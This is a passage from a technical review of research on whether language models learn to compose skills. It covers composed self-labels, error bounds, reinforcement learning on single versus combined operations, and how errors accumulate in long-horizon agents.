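Training on accurate labels did not always produce an equally accurate network. In the last round of the grid experiment, 93.8% of the labels for 13-room grids were correct, but after training on them the network solved only 47.0% of 13-room test grids. It had trained on grids of that size for just one round, which may explain some of the gap.

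### Weak parts, a wrong rule and missing cases

The first way composed labels can fail is that the model isn't good enough at the parts. Shin and colleagues began the same twelve rounds from networks with different amounts of initial training. Networks that initially solved 79.9% of single rooms ended with an average accuracy of 19.4% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while those that solved 99.4% ended at 80.9%. The corridors make the rule correct for every grid, so a composed route is wrong only when the route through some room is wrong. This happened in 38.1% of the weaker networks' labels for two-room grids and 77.1% for 13-room grids, compared with 1.2% and 4.7% for the stronger networks. The effect of a weak start lasts because the network trained on these labels also supplies the answers for the next round.

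The rule for combining the answers can also be wrong. To add 1160 and 2245 in blocks of two digits, the network adds 11 + 22 to get 33 and 60 + 45 to get 105. Both sums are correct, but writing them side by side gives 33105 instead of 3405. The rule has no way to carry the 1 into the next block, so better answers to the parts would not prevent this error. Longer numbers have more places where it can happen, so without a filter the share of correct labels for the newest lengths fell from 38.0% in the first round to 3.2% in the last.

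The filter for addition kept label accuracy above 96% by discarding every problem with a carry between blocks, so the new training data contained no such sums. The trained network could still solve them at test time. Its training data included many carries inside blocks, and it probably learned to carry in the same way at other positions.

Longest run shows why this cannot always be expected. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but the longest run is four in the first string and two in the second, so the rule gives the label "four 1s". A filter can discard such strings by checking whether the digits on either side of the join are the same. But then no remaining label contains a run longer than those in its parts, however many rounds of training follow. When Shin and colleagues tested runs that crossed the join, accuracy fell sharply as these became longer than the longest run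 in either part, and was close to zero when the difference reached three digits, with or without the filter. The average accuracy of 97.6% on ordinary test strings does not reveal this failure.

An earlier conference abstract of the work, also called *Compositional Self-Improvement*, was more optimistic. It described filtering as more than a way to avoid hard cases, because trained models could still generalise to the cases left out. That is true of carries, since a carry at an unfamiliar position requires an operation the network has practised elsewhere, but not of these longer runs, whose answers appear in none of the composed labels.

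Shin and colleagues also explain the problem mathematically. Consider a set of answers, such as all runs of five digits or fewer, that the rule always combines into another answer in the set. If the rule is correct on every problem the filter keeps, a label can fall outside the set only if the answer to some part already does. If such labels make up 0.1% of the total, a network that never gives those answers loses 0.1 percentage points of training accuracy. If there are no such labels, the network loses nothing, so training does not reward learning those answers.

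### How many labels can be wrong

Part errors and rule errors together limit how many composed labels can be wrong. Let ε be the share of labels for which the model got at least one part wrong, and let ξ be the share that would be wrong even if every part were right. Then the share of wrong labels, ρ, satisfies

ρ ≤ ε + ξ.

The reason is that a label composed from correct parts can be wrong only because of the rule, and every other wrong label has at least one wrong part. The errors do not have to be independent. All three shares are shares of the labels that the filter keeps.

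Suppose a question has four parts, the model answers each part correctly 95% of the time, and the rule fails on 5% of questions even when all the parts are right. At most 4 × 5% = 20% of the questions have a wrong part, so at most 25% of the labels are wrong. But if the four part errors always occurred on the same questions, only 5% of the questions would have a wrong part, and at most 10% of the labels would be wrong. Accuracy on each part therefore isn't enough to determine how many labels are wrong.

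Composed labels are better than direct self-labels whenever ε + ξ is lower than the model's error rate when answering the same questions directly. In the example, composing is certain to help if the model gets more than 25% of the whole questions wrong. It may also help at lower error rates, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

The theory guarantees that training will improve a model only if the old model's error rate was more than twice that of the labels, so better labels don't ensure a better model. Suppose 25 of 100 questions have wrong labels. A perfect model would differ from the labels on those 25 questions. Another model could match all 25 wrong labels and answer 25 correctly labeled questions wrong. It would also differ from the labels on 25 questions, but it would be wrong on 50. Training uses only the labels, so it can't distinguish between these two models. In this example, improvement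 is therefore guaranteed only if the old model got more than 50% of the whole questions wrong.

Even that assumes unlimited data and perfect training. With n labels, the full guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new model's error is at most

2ρ + 2√(ln(2|H|/δ) / 2n) + τ.

Here |H| is the number of different functions that training could choose from, one of which must be correct, and τ allows for training that does not quite find the best fit to the labels. For real networks the middle term is far too large. A network with 14.2 million weights of 16 bits each would need about 31 billion labels to reduce it to ten percentage points, and the small networks here received fewer than 200,000 new labels per round. The formula also applies only to questions that the filter keeps, so it does not cover the long runs. It helps explain what can go wrong, but the evidence that composed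 labels work comes from the experiments.

### Command pipelines and questions with several steps

Shin and colleagues then moved to larger language models and less artificial tasks, including writing Bash pipelines. Bash is a language for giving commands to a computer, and a pipeline passes the output of each command to the next. For the instruction to take the first five lines of a text and sort them in descending order, the parts are `head -5` and `sort -r`, and the composed label is `head -5 | sort -r`. A filter checks only that the composed label is a valid pipeline.

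Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, first learned 119 single commands, then trained for three rounds on pipelines of two, three and four commands. In the first round, 90.6% of the labels composed by joining single commands were correct, compared with 7.9% of the labels the model wrote directly for whole pipelines. Joining commands never introduced an error, so the wrong composed labels came from wrong commands.

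After three rounds, the model wrote 88% of pipelines with two to six commands correctly when all the commands had appeared in training pipelines. The researchers had kept 30 commands out of the training pipelines, but the model still practised them one at a time. Accuracy was 73% when a pipeline contained one of these commands and 46% when it contained only these commands. The model could still write them correctly on their own, so the drop came from having to combine them. Even 46% is substantial compositional generalization, though, since direct self-labelling stayed near zero on the same pipelines.

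Part of the improvement came from learning to write longer answers rather than learning to combine commands. Before the three rounds, the model wrote just one command for roughly seven in ten of the instructions that called for several, but it had mostly stopped doing this after the first round. But later rounds also raised accuracy on pipelines of four to six commands when the model could already write every command alone, so it was learning more than answer length.

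The proclamation question illustrates Shin and colleagues' second task, which uses a question collection called MuSiQue. Each question requires two to four facts from a set of passages and comes with a list of sub-questions. The model answers these in order, puts each answer into the next sub-question, and uses the last answer as the label. When tested, it sees only the original question and the passages.

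A model with 9 billion parameters improved from 43.1% to 59.2% accuracy on two-step questions and from 38.3% to 51.5% on four-step questions. Its accuracy on four-step questions rose even in the first two rounds, when it trained only on questions with two and three steps. Models with 2 and 4 billion parameters also improved. At all three sizes, composed labels did better than direct self-labels by 11 to 17 percentage points.

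The labels were much less accurate than in the Bash experiment. In the first round, 65.2% of the largest model's composed labels were correct, compared with 53.2% of its direct self-labels. For the smallest model, the figures were 44.8% and 28.9%. More than 80% of the wrong labels in that round had their first error in the final step. For the largest model, 36.8% of all labels for four-step questions were correct despite an apparent error in one of the steps. Some of these errors may be harmless, because the scoring of individual steps did not accept alternative wordings, but a correct label is not good evidence that every step was correct.

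One can also skip this training and use the decomposition at test time. The initial model answers each part, and a program combines the answers. Shin and colleagues found that when the rule always worked, this method was more accurate than the trained model, scoring 88.6% against 80.9% on grids and 94.9% against 88.1% on Bash pipelines. On addition problems, where the rule fails for most long sums, it scored only 23.2%, against 93.7% for the trained model. Training can therefore overcome some faults of the rule, and the trained model no longer needs the decomposition. But when a reliable decomposition is available at test time, training the model to do without it may reduce accuracy.

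### A starting point for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from a final reward has trouble getting started when a model almost never succeeds, because there is too little success to reinforce. Training on composed labels can produce the first few successes. Shin and colleagues trained a small network to apply one or two operations to a string of letters, such as reordering them, then tested it on chains of five operations. With reinforcement learning alone, the network generated 80 million tokens without a correct attempt. In other runs, it first trained briefly on composed labels for 512 problems, and 77% of those labels were correct. This raised its accuracy to 11.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 19.2% within 40 million tokens.

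The advantage was smaller when reinforcement learning could make progress by itself. On Python programs that apply three functions in turn, training on composed labels followed by reinforcement learning reached 55.6%, while reinforcement learning alone reached 54.3% but needed twice as many tokens. Both results are well below the initial models' scores when given a decomposition at test time, which were 77.3% on the strings and 92.2% on the Python programs.

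Wrong composed labels matter less in this use, because the reward comes from the true answer. But for tasks beyond human scale, there may be no true answer to check against. One solution is to build new whole tasks out of smaller problems whose answers are known. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this with mathematics problems in *Composition-RL*. In one example, the first problem is to find X, the sum of all n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The answer is 7. They then replace the number 1 in a second problem with Y and add that Y is 6 less than X. The answer to the second problem stays the same, but the model now has to solve the first problem to find it.

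Such joined problems are useful because models soon learn to solve the original ones every time and then have nothing more to learn from them. Replacing the originals with the same number of joined problems raised the average score on six mathematics and general tests from 28.1% to 30.3% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 29.2% to 40.7% for one with 30 billion.

Longer chains need to be introduced gradually. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked up to five school mathematics problems so that each used the answer to the one before. Training only on chains of five did not improve accuracy on long chains, because the model solved too few of them to learn from. Starting with single problems and adding one at a time raised accuracy on chains of five from 3.57% to 9.82%. This training also improved results on competition problems that had not been assembled from parts.

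These two experiments are the most encouraging for decomposed supervision, since people only have to verify the answers to the small problems. But the whole tasks are artificial. When someone joins a question about wages to one about letters by putting the first answer into the second, the correct final answer follows from the answers to the parts. This method doesn't provide the correct answer to a question that people already have and whose answers they cannot judge. The gains on competition problems suggest that practice on artificial tasks helps with natural ones, but the researchers could still check the answers to those problems.

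### Where the decompositions come from

In all of these experiments, someone had already decided how to divide the task. Christiano and colleagues wrote a program for each of their five problems, and H′ only had to imitate it. Wu and colleagues cut books by length. In Shin and colleagues' work, the grids are built from separate rooms, the Bash instructions list their steps in order, and the sub-questions come with the MuSiQue dataset. The models therefore did not have to discover a decomposition, and nobody had to worry about obfuscated decompositions, in which the parts look reasonable but the model cannot answer them reliably.

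Shin and colleagues also had the true answers, which they used to measure errors but not to select the composed labels. This is how they know that 77.1% of the weaker networks' labels for 13-room grids were wrong and that long runs were missing. Without the true answers, a model that agrees with its own faulty labels could appear to be improving.

The filters also require knowledge of the task. Anyone who understands carrying can see when adding blocks will fail. It is less clear what the filter would be for choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, the example Christiano and colleagues use to motivate amplification. They suggest comparing the designs' usefulness, cost and risks, and splitting each of these further. Combining the answers then requires weighing a shorter journey for one group of passengers against higher costs for everyone. Christiano and colleagues hope that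 the model will learn such value judgments from how a person combines the answers. If that person consistently overlooks something, no composed label will reflect it, even if all the parts are correct.

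## Training on the parts alone

Composed labels take work to assemble, so it would be simpler to train a model only on the parts and let it combine them itself. Since 2025, several groups have tested how well this works by training a model on single skills (atomic training), then giving it problems that need those skills together. The most useful experiments also train an identical model on combined problems (composed-task training) for comparison.

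### Single operations against sequences

He and colleagues ran this comparison on data structures, standard ways for a program to organise data. The simplest of their five structures is a numbered list. An atomic problem asks for the result of one operation, such as inserting a 4 at position 2, and a compound problem asks for the result of a series of operations. One compound problem starts with the list 94, 89, 79, 60, 41, 48, and its first two instructions are both to delete the number at position 4. Positions count from zero, so the first deletion removes 41. The 48 then moves into position 4, and the second deletion removes it. A model that has practised only single deletions has never worked on a list it changed itself.

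The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on atomic problems and another on compound problems. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization, the reinforcement learning method behind most of the experiments in this section. The model writes several answers to each problem (here five), and each answer earns 1 if its final result is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Both copies trained for 30 steps, with 128 problems per step, on structures with 5 to 10 elements. The tests used structures with up to 30 elements. In compound problems, larger structures also came with more operations.

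He and colleagues repeated the comparison at three levels of difficulty:

- At the first level, every operation is an insertion. Atomic training improved accuracy on compound problems only marginally. Compound training improved accuracy on both kinds.
- At the second level, a problem mixes insertions and deletions at random. On compound problems, the atomic copy did little or no better than the original model, and it stayed close to the original as the number of switches between the two operations grew. Two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.
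- At the third level, the work branches and merges. The model halves a list repeatedly until it reaches single numbers, then works back up, combining the summaries of two halves into a summary of both. All the copies were nearly perfect at the separate steps. On the whole construction, the atomic copy's accuracy soon fell almost to zero as the lists grew. The compound copy did much better, but it also declined steeply.

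Each copy trained for thirty steps, but a compound problem with ten operations gives a model ten times as much practice at operations as an atomic problem does. This could explain some of the difference at the first two levels. It can't explain much at the third, where the copy trained on atomic problems had almost nothing left to learn about the individual operations and still failed.

Transfer from compound to atomic problems was much easier. The copy trained on compound problems scored about as well on atomic problems as the copy trained only on them. He et al. attribute the asymmetry to errors that accumulate over a sequence and to mid-sequence situations that atomic training rarely covers.

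Compound practice had limits too. It still helped when search trees were more lopsided or when graphs were more or less densely connected. But it helped only modestly when a problem needed an operation the model had not practised, such as dividing points in a plane along one of two dimensions, or when a familiar problem appeared as a story about clinic appointments. Training directly on the problems with points in a plane worked far better.

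The reward in these experiments depended only on the final result. The program could also have checked every intermediate state of a list, a form of process supervision. He and colleagues dropped this idea because requiring the model to write these states in a machine-readable format lowered its accuracy in preliminary tests.

They also ran a small pilot on a more practical skill, calling software tools. One copy of the model trained on 300 requests that each needed one function call, and another on 300 requests that each needed several, such as looking up the weather in a few cities. The single-call copy again did poorly on requests for several calls, while the other did well on both kinds of request. This is weaker evidence about composition than the data-structure results. Looking up the weather in Paris doesn't depend on the result for London, so the single-call copy may just have learned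 to stop after one call, much as Shin and colleagues' model at first stopped after one Bash command.

### Functions with meaningless names

Language models have seen many examples of lists and deletions before an experiment like this begins, so it is hard to tell which skills the training added. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing the skills. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or doubling each letter, and gave them uninformative names such as func_16.

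Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned the functions one at a time. It wrote worked examples for each function with the definition in its prompt. The researchers kept the correct examples, deleted the definitions and fine-tuned the model on what remained, so that it had to recall what a function such as func_16 does without the definition in its prompt.

In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, one copy of the model practised single functions, another practised pairs such as func_16(func_15(x)), and a third practised both. This stage used some of the functions and the tests used the others, so the test problems combined functions that the model had only ever used one at a time.

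The copy trained on single functions reached about 90% accuracy on them but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on anything longer. The copy trained on pairs reached 64% on pairs. It also improved on longer problems it had not been trained on, from about 5% to 30% with three functions and from 1% to 15% with four.

The types of error explain most of this difference. Yuan and colleagues used another language model to classify the errors in answers to three-function problems. In more than half of cases, the copy that practised single functions ignored the composition, for instance by applying one function and stopping. In more than a third, it misread how the functions fitted together. The copy that practised pairs never ignored the composition. It solved 28.1% of the problems, and its most common error was a mistake within a single function. Reinforcement learning on pairs taught it to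 follow the structure of the problem, which more practice on single functions did not do.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether training gave the model a new ability or only made it use an existing one more often. If it only did the latter, the original model should catch up given enough attempts, so they sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. The original model nearly caught up on problems with one or two functions. On problems with five functions, a copy trained on single functions and pairs led it by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024.

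*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result with the pretraining also controlled. The network first learned from chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. Reinforcement learning with only a final reward then let it solve new problems that the pretrained network rarely solved even with many more attempts.

#### Practising composition on a different task

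The most important result for decomposed supervision comes from a second task, Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target by doing arithmetic on a few whole numbers. From 3, 5 and 7, for example, it can make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the basic skills of both tasks, then trained copies of it with reinforcement learning on the string task only. On Countdown problems with three numbers, accuracy was about 17% without reinforcement learning, 20% after training on single string functions and 35% after training that included pairs of them.

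This suggests a way around the lack of answers for whole tasks. A model could practise combining parts on tasks that people can check, and learn only the parts of tasks that they can't. The evidence for this is still slight. The best model solved only about 6% of Countdown problems with four numbers. Even the basic Countdown skill includes some composition, because the smallest problem already joins two numbers. Models also still needed to learn the parts, since one that had practised pairs of string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

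#### Fine-tuning on the same pairs

Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs. In this method, which Uesato and colleagues also used, the model trains only on its own correct attempts. After several rounds, the model solved only 15% of new pairs and never more than 2.6% of three-function problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that rejection fine-tuning helped early on, but the gains then levelled off.

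Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is itself important. Results from He and colleagues also suggest this. They fine-tuned a model on worked solutions written from templates, and it did well at the lengths it was trained on but much worse at greater lengths. Reinforcement learning worked better there.

But fine-tuning can teach composition in other circumstances. After ordinary fine-tuning on composed labels, Shin and colleagues' models could combine Bash commands that they had only practised separately. A likely reason for the difference is the supply of good examples. Rejection fine-tuning depends on the model's own correct attempts, which are scarce if it rarely combines the parts, whereas composed labels come from a rule that already combines them correctly. Reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely, while rejection fine-tuning discards them. Yuan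 and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

### Whether reinforcement learning can start from nothing

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a model that had learned only single functions in fine-tuning later learned composition from rewards. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Select and Improve* and got the opposite result.

Their problems use arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap round after 10, so 7 + 5 = 1. Each problem also gives the numbers arbitrary labels, which makes it harder for the model to fall back on ordinary arithmetic. In an evaluation problem, the model applies a series of steps to a known number. In an inversion problem, it sees the steps and the result and has to find the starting number. A composition problem chains several of these together. In one example, roughly paraphrased without the labels, multiplying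 an unknown number by 5 gives 5, adding that number to a second unknown number gives 1, and the model has to find the second number. The first number is 1, so the second is 0.

The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on evaluation and inversion problems with 2 to 5 steps. They also trained one version on two-part compositions, with a single step in each part. They then used reinforcement learning to train both versions on compositions with 3 to 5 parts. The version trained on two-part compositions improved substantially. The other did not improve, although it had learned the skills that each part needs.

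This result is surprising because an ordinary five-step problem is also a chain, in which each step uses the result of the one before, and the failing version had plenty of practice with such chains. Reinforcement learning could also lengthen the chains a model could solve. One model had learned to solve inversion problems by working backwards from the result. Its accuracy on problems with 6 to 9 steps was 38.9% before reinforcement learning. This rose to 96.0% after practice on problems of that length, but fell to 25.6% after practice on the familiar 2 to 5 steps. So the model could extend a pattern of reasoning it already used, provided that the practice problems were harder than those it knew, but it did not discover that the answer to one problem can become a number in the next.

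Another of their experiments fits this account. Working forwards through the steps suits evaluation problems, and working backwards suits inversion problems. After reinforcement learning, a model that had learned only to work backwards scored 50.8% on an even mix of the two problem types, and one that had learned only to work forwards scored 58.3%. A model that had seen both methods learned through reinforcement learning when to use each, and scored 95.7%. In these experiments, reinforcement learning never produced a method the model hadn't already learned.

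#### What could explain the disagreement

Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out the tension with Yuan and colleagues but don't resolve it. The experiments differ in at least three ways that could matter.

How often the model succeeds at the start may matter most. Group Relative Policy Optimization learns from differences between answers to the same problem, so the model learns almost nothing about what works if every answer is wrong. In groups of eight answers, the size Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, 83% of groups contain at least one success if one answer in five is correct, but fewer than 1% do if one in a thousand is correct. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, the shortest possible compositions, and their model was already solving some problems with three functions, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with three to five parts. Training the version that failed on two-part compositions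 first, also with reinforcement learning, would test this explanation directly, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues report no such test.

Pretraining may also have taught the models different things. Nested calls such as f(g(x)) are common in computer code, and a model with 8 billion parameters has presumably seen a great many. Yuan and colleagues' model may already have known how to read them and only had to apply this to functions with strange names. In that case, it learned only single functions during the experiment, but it had learned how to combine functions in pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues' network doesn't settle the question, since it too had learned from chains of rewriting steps before any reinforcement learning.

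The fine-tuning also differed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model went through 2,048 examples 20 times. In the version without compositions, every example followed a template that ended after one problem, which may have taught the model to stop after one. Yuan and colleagues' model learned from explanations it had written, which probably changed its behavior less.

Under all of these explanations, reinforcement learning can strengthen composition once a model sometimes succeeds at it. They differ on whether the first successes come from pretraining, fine-tuning examples or short enough problems. This is consistent with Shin and colleagues' results on chains of string operations, where composed labels gave reinforcement learning its first few successes.

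### Problems that don't say how to combine the parts

A question such as func_16(func_15(x)) specifies which skills to use and in what order, but most difficult problems don't. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested combinations that the model has to find for itself. They wrote 40 programs that generate mathematics problems, each requiring one main method. They then trained Qwen models on separate methods and tested them on problems that need two.

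In one example, the model is trained to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, such as 21,385 and 2,961, and to find the roots of a polynomial. It is then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. Solving this requires recognizing that factoring a polynomial lets you look for common factors as you would with whole numbers. Sun and colleagues chose such problems to exclude tasks that only require applying one skill after another.

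Reinforcement learning on the separate methods clearly improved the models on harder problems of a familiar type, but brought only limited gains on problems that combined methods. Yuan and colleagues attribute the limited gains to the training, which never rewarded the models for combining methods. That is plausible, and their experiment shows that such a reward can matter a lot. But a model that has learned to apply two named functions in order may not have learned to recognize which two methods a problem needs.

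Ma and Anand (2026) tested this kind of search directly in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. Their model is given coloured grids before and after a change and has to write a program that makes the change, choosing from 119 basic operations such as rotating or recolouring a grid. After fine-tuning on programs with one operation, reinforcement learning produced no successes on problems that needed two.

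This agrees with Krishnamurthy and colleagues. Ma and Anand's models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, so small size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But their task also makes early successes much rarer than in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, because the model has to choose from as many as 119 × 119 = 14,161 ordered pairs of operations, and nothing in the question indicates which pair is right.

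#### Parts as a supplement

Training on the parts can still help when combined with training on the whole. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose the best move in a chess position. They also trained some models on two related skills, predicting the position after a move and naming a legal move. For a model with 14 billion parameters reading positions as board diagrams, this raised the share of best moves found from 20.6% to 22.6%. Training on three times as many best-move examples gave a similar result, 22.2%. But training the component skills separately and combining them only at test time did not recover these gains.

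The same work includes a chess task with more obvious parts. Chess programs often store a position as a compact line of characters, which is difficult for language models to update. Before any training, Qwen3-8B scored 47.4% at predicting the position after a move when it read and wrote diagrams, but only 3.9% with the compact notation, with partial credit for each correct row of the board. The task can therefore be split into converting the line to a diagram, making the move there and converting the result back. A model trained on this whole sequence got 91.2% of positions exactly right, compared with 61.3% for one trained to produce the new line directly from the old one. The parts were useful here, but the training examples also showed the model how to join them.

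A result from Xu and colleagues also fits this pattern. Models gained more from joined mathematics problems than from the separate problems used to make them.

### How few composed examples are enough

Ma and Anand measured how many composed examples a model needs to start combining operations. They added two-operation programs to the fine-tuning data, and success on new two-operation problems rose steadily from 0% with no such programs to 33.6% with 250. The successes covered 139 of the 427 pairs of operations in the tests, so the model had not just memorised a few combinations. The measure is generous, because a problem counts as solved if any of 64 attempts produces a correct program. Adding up to 1,000 more single-operation programs instead had almost no effect.

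The examples also have to require composition. Mirroring a grid vertically and then horizontally looks like two operations, but the result is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is one operation in the model's toolkit. Ma and Anand call such a program reducible. Even a program that can't be shortened may seem reducible if the grids shown to the model happen to fit a simpler program, so they chose the grids to rule this out as well. For a model with 8 billion parameters, success on new two-operation problems depended heavily on both precautions:

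| | Grids chosen to exclude simpler programs | Ordinary grids |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that need two operations | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Programs that one operation could replace | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Shortcuts also did harm when only some of the examples had them. Ma and Anand kept the total at 100 examples and replaced more and more of the good ones with ones that had a shortcut. The model solved 14.7% of problems when 16% of the examples had a shortcut, but only 3.6% when 77% did. Anyone who builds composed tasks automatically therefore has to check that a model can't solve them with a single skill.

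Even training on good examples did little to help models solve problems that needed more operations than the examples did. Models trained on programs with one and two operations solved about 1% of three-operation problems. Adding 250 three-operation programs raised this to 9.2%, and adding 500 raised it to 10.6%, but success on four-operation problems never exceeded 3.0%. Reinforcement learning didn't help with problems that needed more operations either. On two-operation problems, it added only 2.1 percentage points when models had 64 attempts, and nothing when they had 256 or more.

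This is much less transfer than Yuan and colleagues saw, where practice on pairs carried over to three and four functions. The difference is probably that their questions spelled out the composition, so an extra function only added one more step of a procedure the model already followed. When the model has to find the composition itself, an extra operation multiplies the number of possibilities by up to 119. Even with the steps given, accuracy in Yuan and colleagues' experiment fell by about half with each additional function.

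The composed examples can be few and short, which is encouraging for decomposed supervision. People may well be able to check two combined steps of a task that is far too long for them to check in full. They would still be relying on the model to generalize from two steps to hundreds, and none of these experiments tests anything close to that. The experiments also used fairly small models, so they are better evidence about what each kind of practice adds than about the limits of larger models.

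In all the main comparisons, shown in the table, training on the parts alone did little to improve performance on the whole task. Training on combining the parts helped most on problems of similar depth that used skills the model already had.

| Study | What the model practised | What the test required | Did it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Single operations on data structures | Sequences and merging branches | Little, and almost none for long merging problems |
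| He and colleagues | Compound problems of length 5–10 | Single operations, and compound problems up to length 30 | Yes, but less as problems grew |
| Yuan and colleagues | Single string functions | Two or more functions | Below 25% for two, near zero beyond |
| Yuan and colleagues | Pairs of string functions | Three and four functions | About 30% and 15% |
| Yuan and colleagues | String functions singly and in pairs, after learning Countdown basics | Countdown with three numbers | 35%, against 17% without the string practice |
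| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Ordinary problems, then rewards on 3–5 parts | Compositions of 3–5 parts | No improvement |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | The same, with two-part examples before the rewards | Compositions of 3–5 parts | Substantial improvement |
| Sun and colleagues | Separate mathematical methods | Problems that need two methods | Limited gains |
| Ma and Anand | One-operation programs, then rewards | Two-operation programs | 0% |
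| Ma and Anand | The same programs plus 250 that need two operations, no rewards | New two-operation programs | 33.6% within 64 attempts |
| Ma and Anand | One- and two-operation programs | Three- and four-operation programs | About 1% |
| Kim and colleagues | Chess skills learned separately | Best move, combining the skills at test time | Did not match joint training |

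## How small errors and unfamiliar inputs add up

Some of the models trained on parts failed because they didn't combine the parts. For example, some applied one function and stopped. But a model that runs every part in the right order can still fail on most whole tasks, even if it rarely gets a part wrong.

### Multiplying the error rates

Suppose a task has N steps, every step has to be right, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of completing the task is then p^N. At 99% per step, this is about 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100, and it falls below half at 69. The number of steps a model can complete with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p), so at 99.9% per step, the chance of success falls to half at about 693 steps. Small gains in accuracy therefore let a model complete much longer tasks, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion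 of Diminishing Returns*.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. Even without corrections, the success rate depends heavily on how errors are distributed across tasks. On 100-step tasks, a model that gets 99% of all steps right completes 99% of the tasks if its mistakes all fall in the other 1%, but none if it makes exactly one mistake in every task.

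Repairing errors matters as much as avoiding them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never repairs errors, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance at each step of repairing a contaminated run. The numbers are invented, but agents do differ a lot in how often they recover.

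### Errors that spread and errors that get fixed

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by AI agents, using human labels of the agents' mistakes. In software engineering, the agents got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In general computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. The agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake.

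Whether agents recovered from mistakes depended mostly on feedback from the environment. Software agents usually overlooked their own mistakes but still solved 72% of tasks, because a failing test exposed the problem. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks. Similarly, in *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival game, every agent that began to starve eventually found food, but agents left out details of longer jobs when no error message prompted them.

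Errors could also cluster because some tasks are hard throughout, without one error causing the next. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) partly rules this out with data from 22 models that each attempted the same 108 tasks three times. With the model and the task held fixed, a call to an unusual tool made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. A tool counts as unusual if no more than half of the successful runs used it, so calling one isn't necessarily a mistake. A task can also have one difficult stretch, which could produce several unusual calls in a row without one causing the next.

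Many errors in a model's chain of thought don't affect its answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), errors near the beginning carried through to the answer in 33.5% of cases, and errors near the end in 22.5%. In the other cases, the model either corrected the error or bypassed it.

It is hard to tell from success rates alone whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's risk of failure is the same for each minute the task would take a person, which would give every agent a half-life. Ord later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on, but Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curve of success against task length can't show that the risk falls.

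Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at every step and the other half carry a 20% risk. The average risk at the first step is 10.5%. After 20 steps, nearly all the runs on the risky tasks have failed, and the average risk for the remaining runs is about 1.3%, even though the risk within each task never changed. Running the same task several times helps to show whether risk falls within tasks or the average falls only because runs on riskier tasks fail sooner. For the five most capable models in one dataset, Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling risk. In a later dataset, the result depended on how the researchers had obtained the human completion times.

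### What accuracy on the parts can guarantee

So far, we have assumed that every step of a given task is equally difficult. In practice, a model can be excellent on the parts it usually sees and poor on the parts that a whole task needs. He and colleagues prove a bound that allows for this difference.

A context is an operation together with its input, such as "find the year of death" with the input "George III". For each context c, let q(c) be its share of the training on parts, and let e(c) be how often the model gets it wrong. The model's error rate on the parts, ε, is the sum of q(c) × e(c) over all contexts. Let v(c) be the number of times a whole task of T steps is expected to reach c. More exactly, it is the sum, over the T steps, of the probability of facing c at that step given that the model has made no mistake so far.

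The coverage factor C is the largest value of v(c)/q(c) for any context. It is high if whole tasks often need something that is rare in training. The bound is

P(failure on the whole) ≤ C × ε.

The chance of failing on the whole task is at most the coverage factor C times the error rate on the parts, ε. This holds because the model can fail the whole task only if it makes a first mistake in some context. The chance that it makes its first mistake in context c is at most v(c) × e(c), which is at most C × q(c) × e(c) by the definition of C. Adding this up over all contexts gives C × ε.

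The coverage factor can't be smaller than the number of steps, provided the model has some chance of reaching each step without a mistake. A task has T steps, so the values of v(c) add up to T, while the shares q(c) add up to 1. If every v(c) were less than T × q(c), the total would be less than T. The factor equals T only if training contains the contexts in the same proportions as the whole tasks. In that case, for 20 steps at 99% accuracy per step, the bound on the failure rate is 20%, slightly more than the 18% that independent errors would produce.

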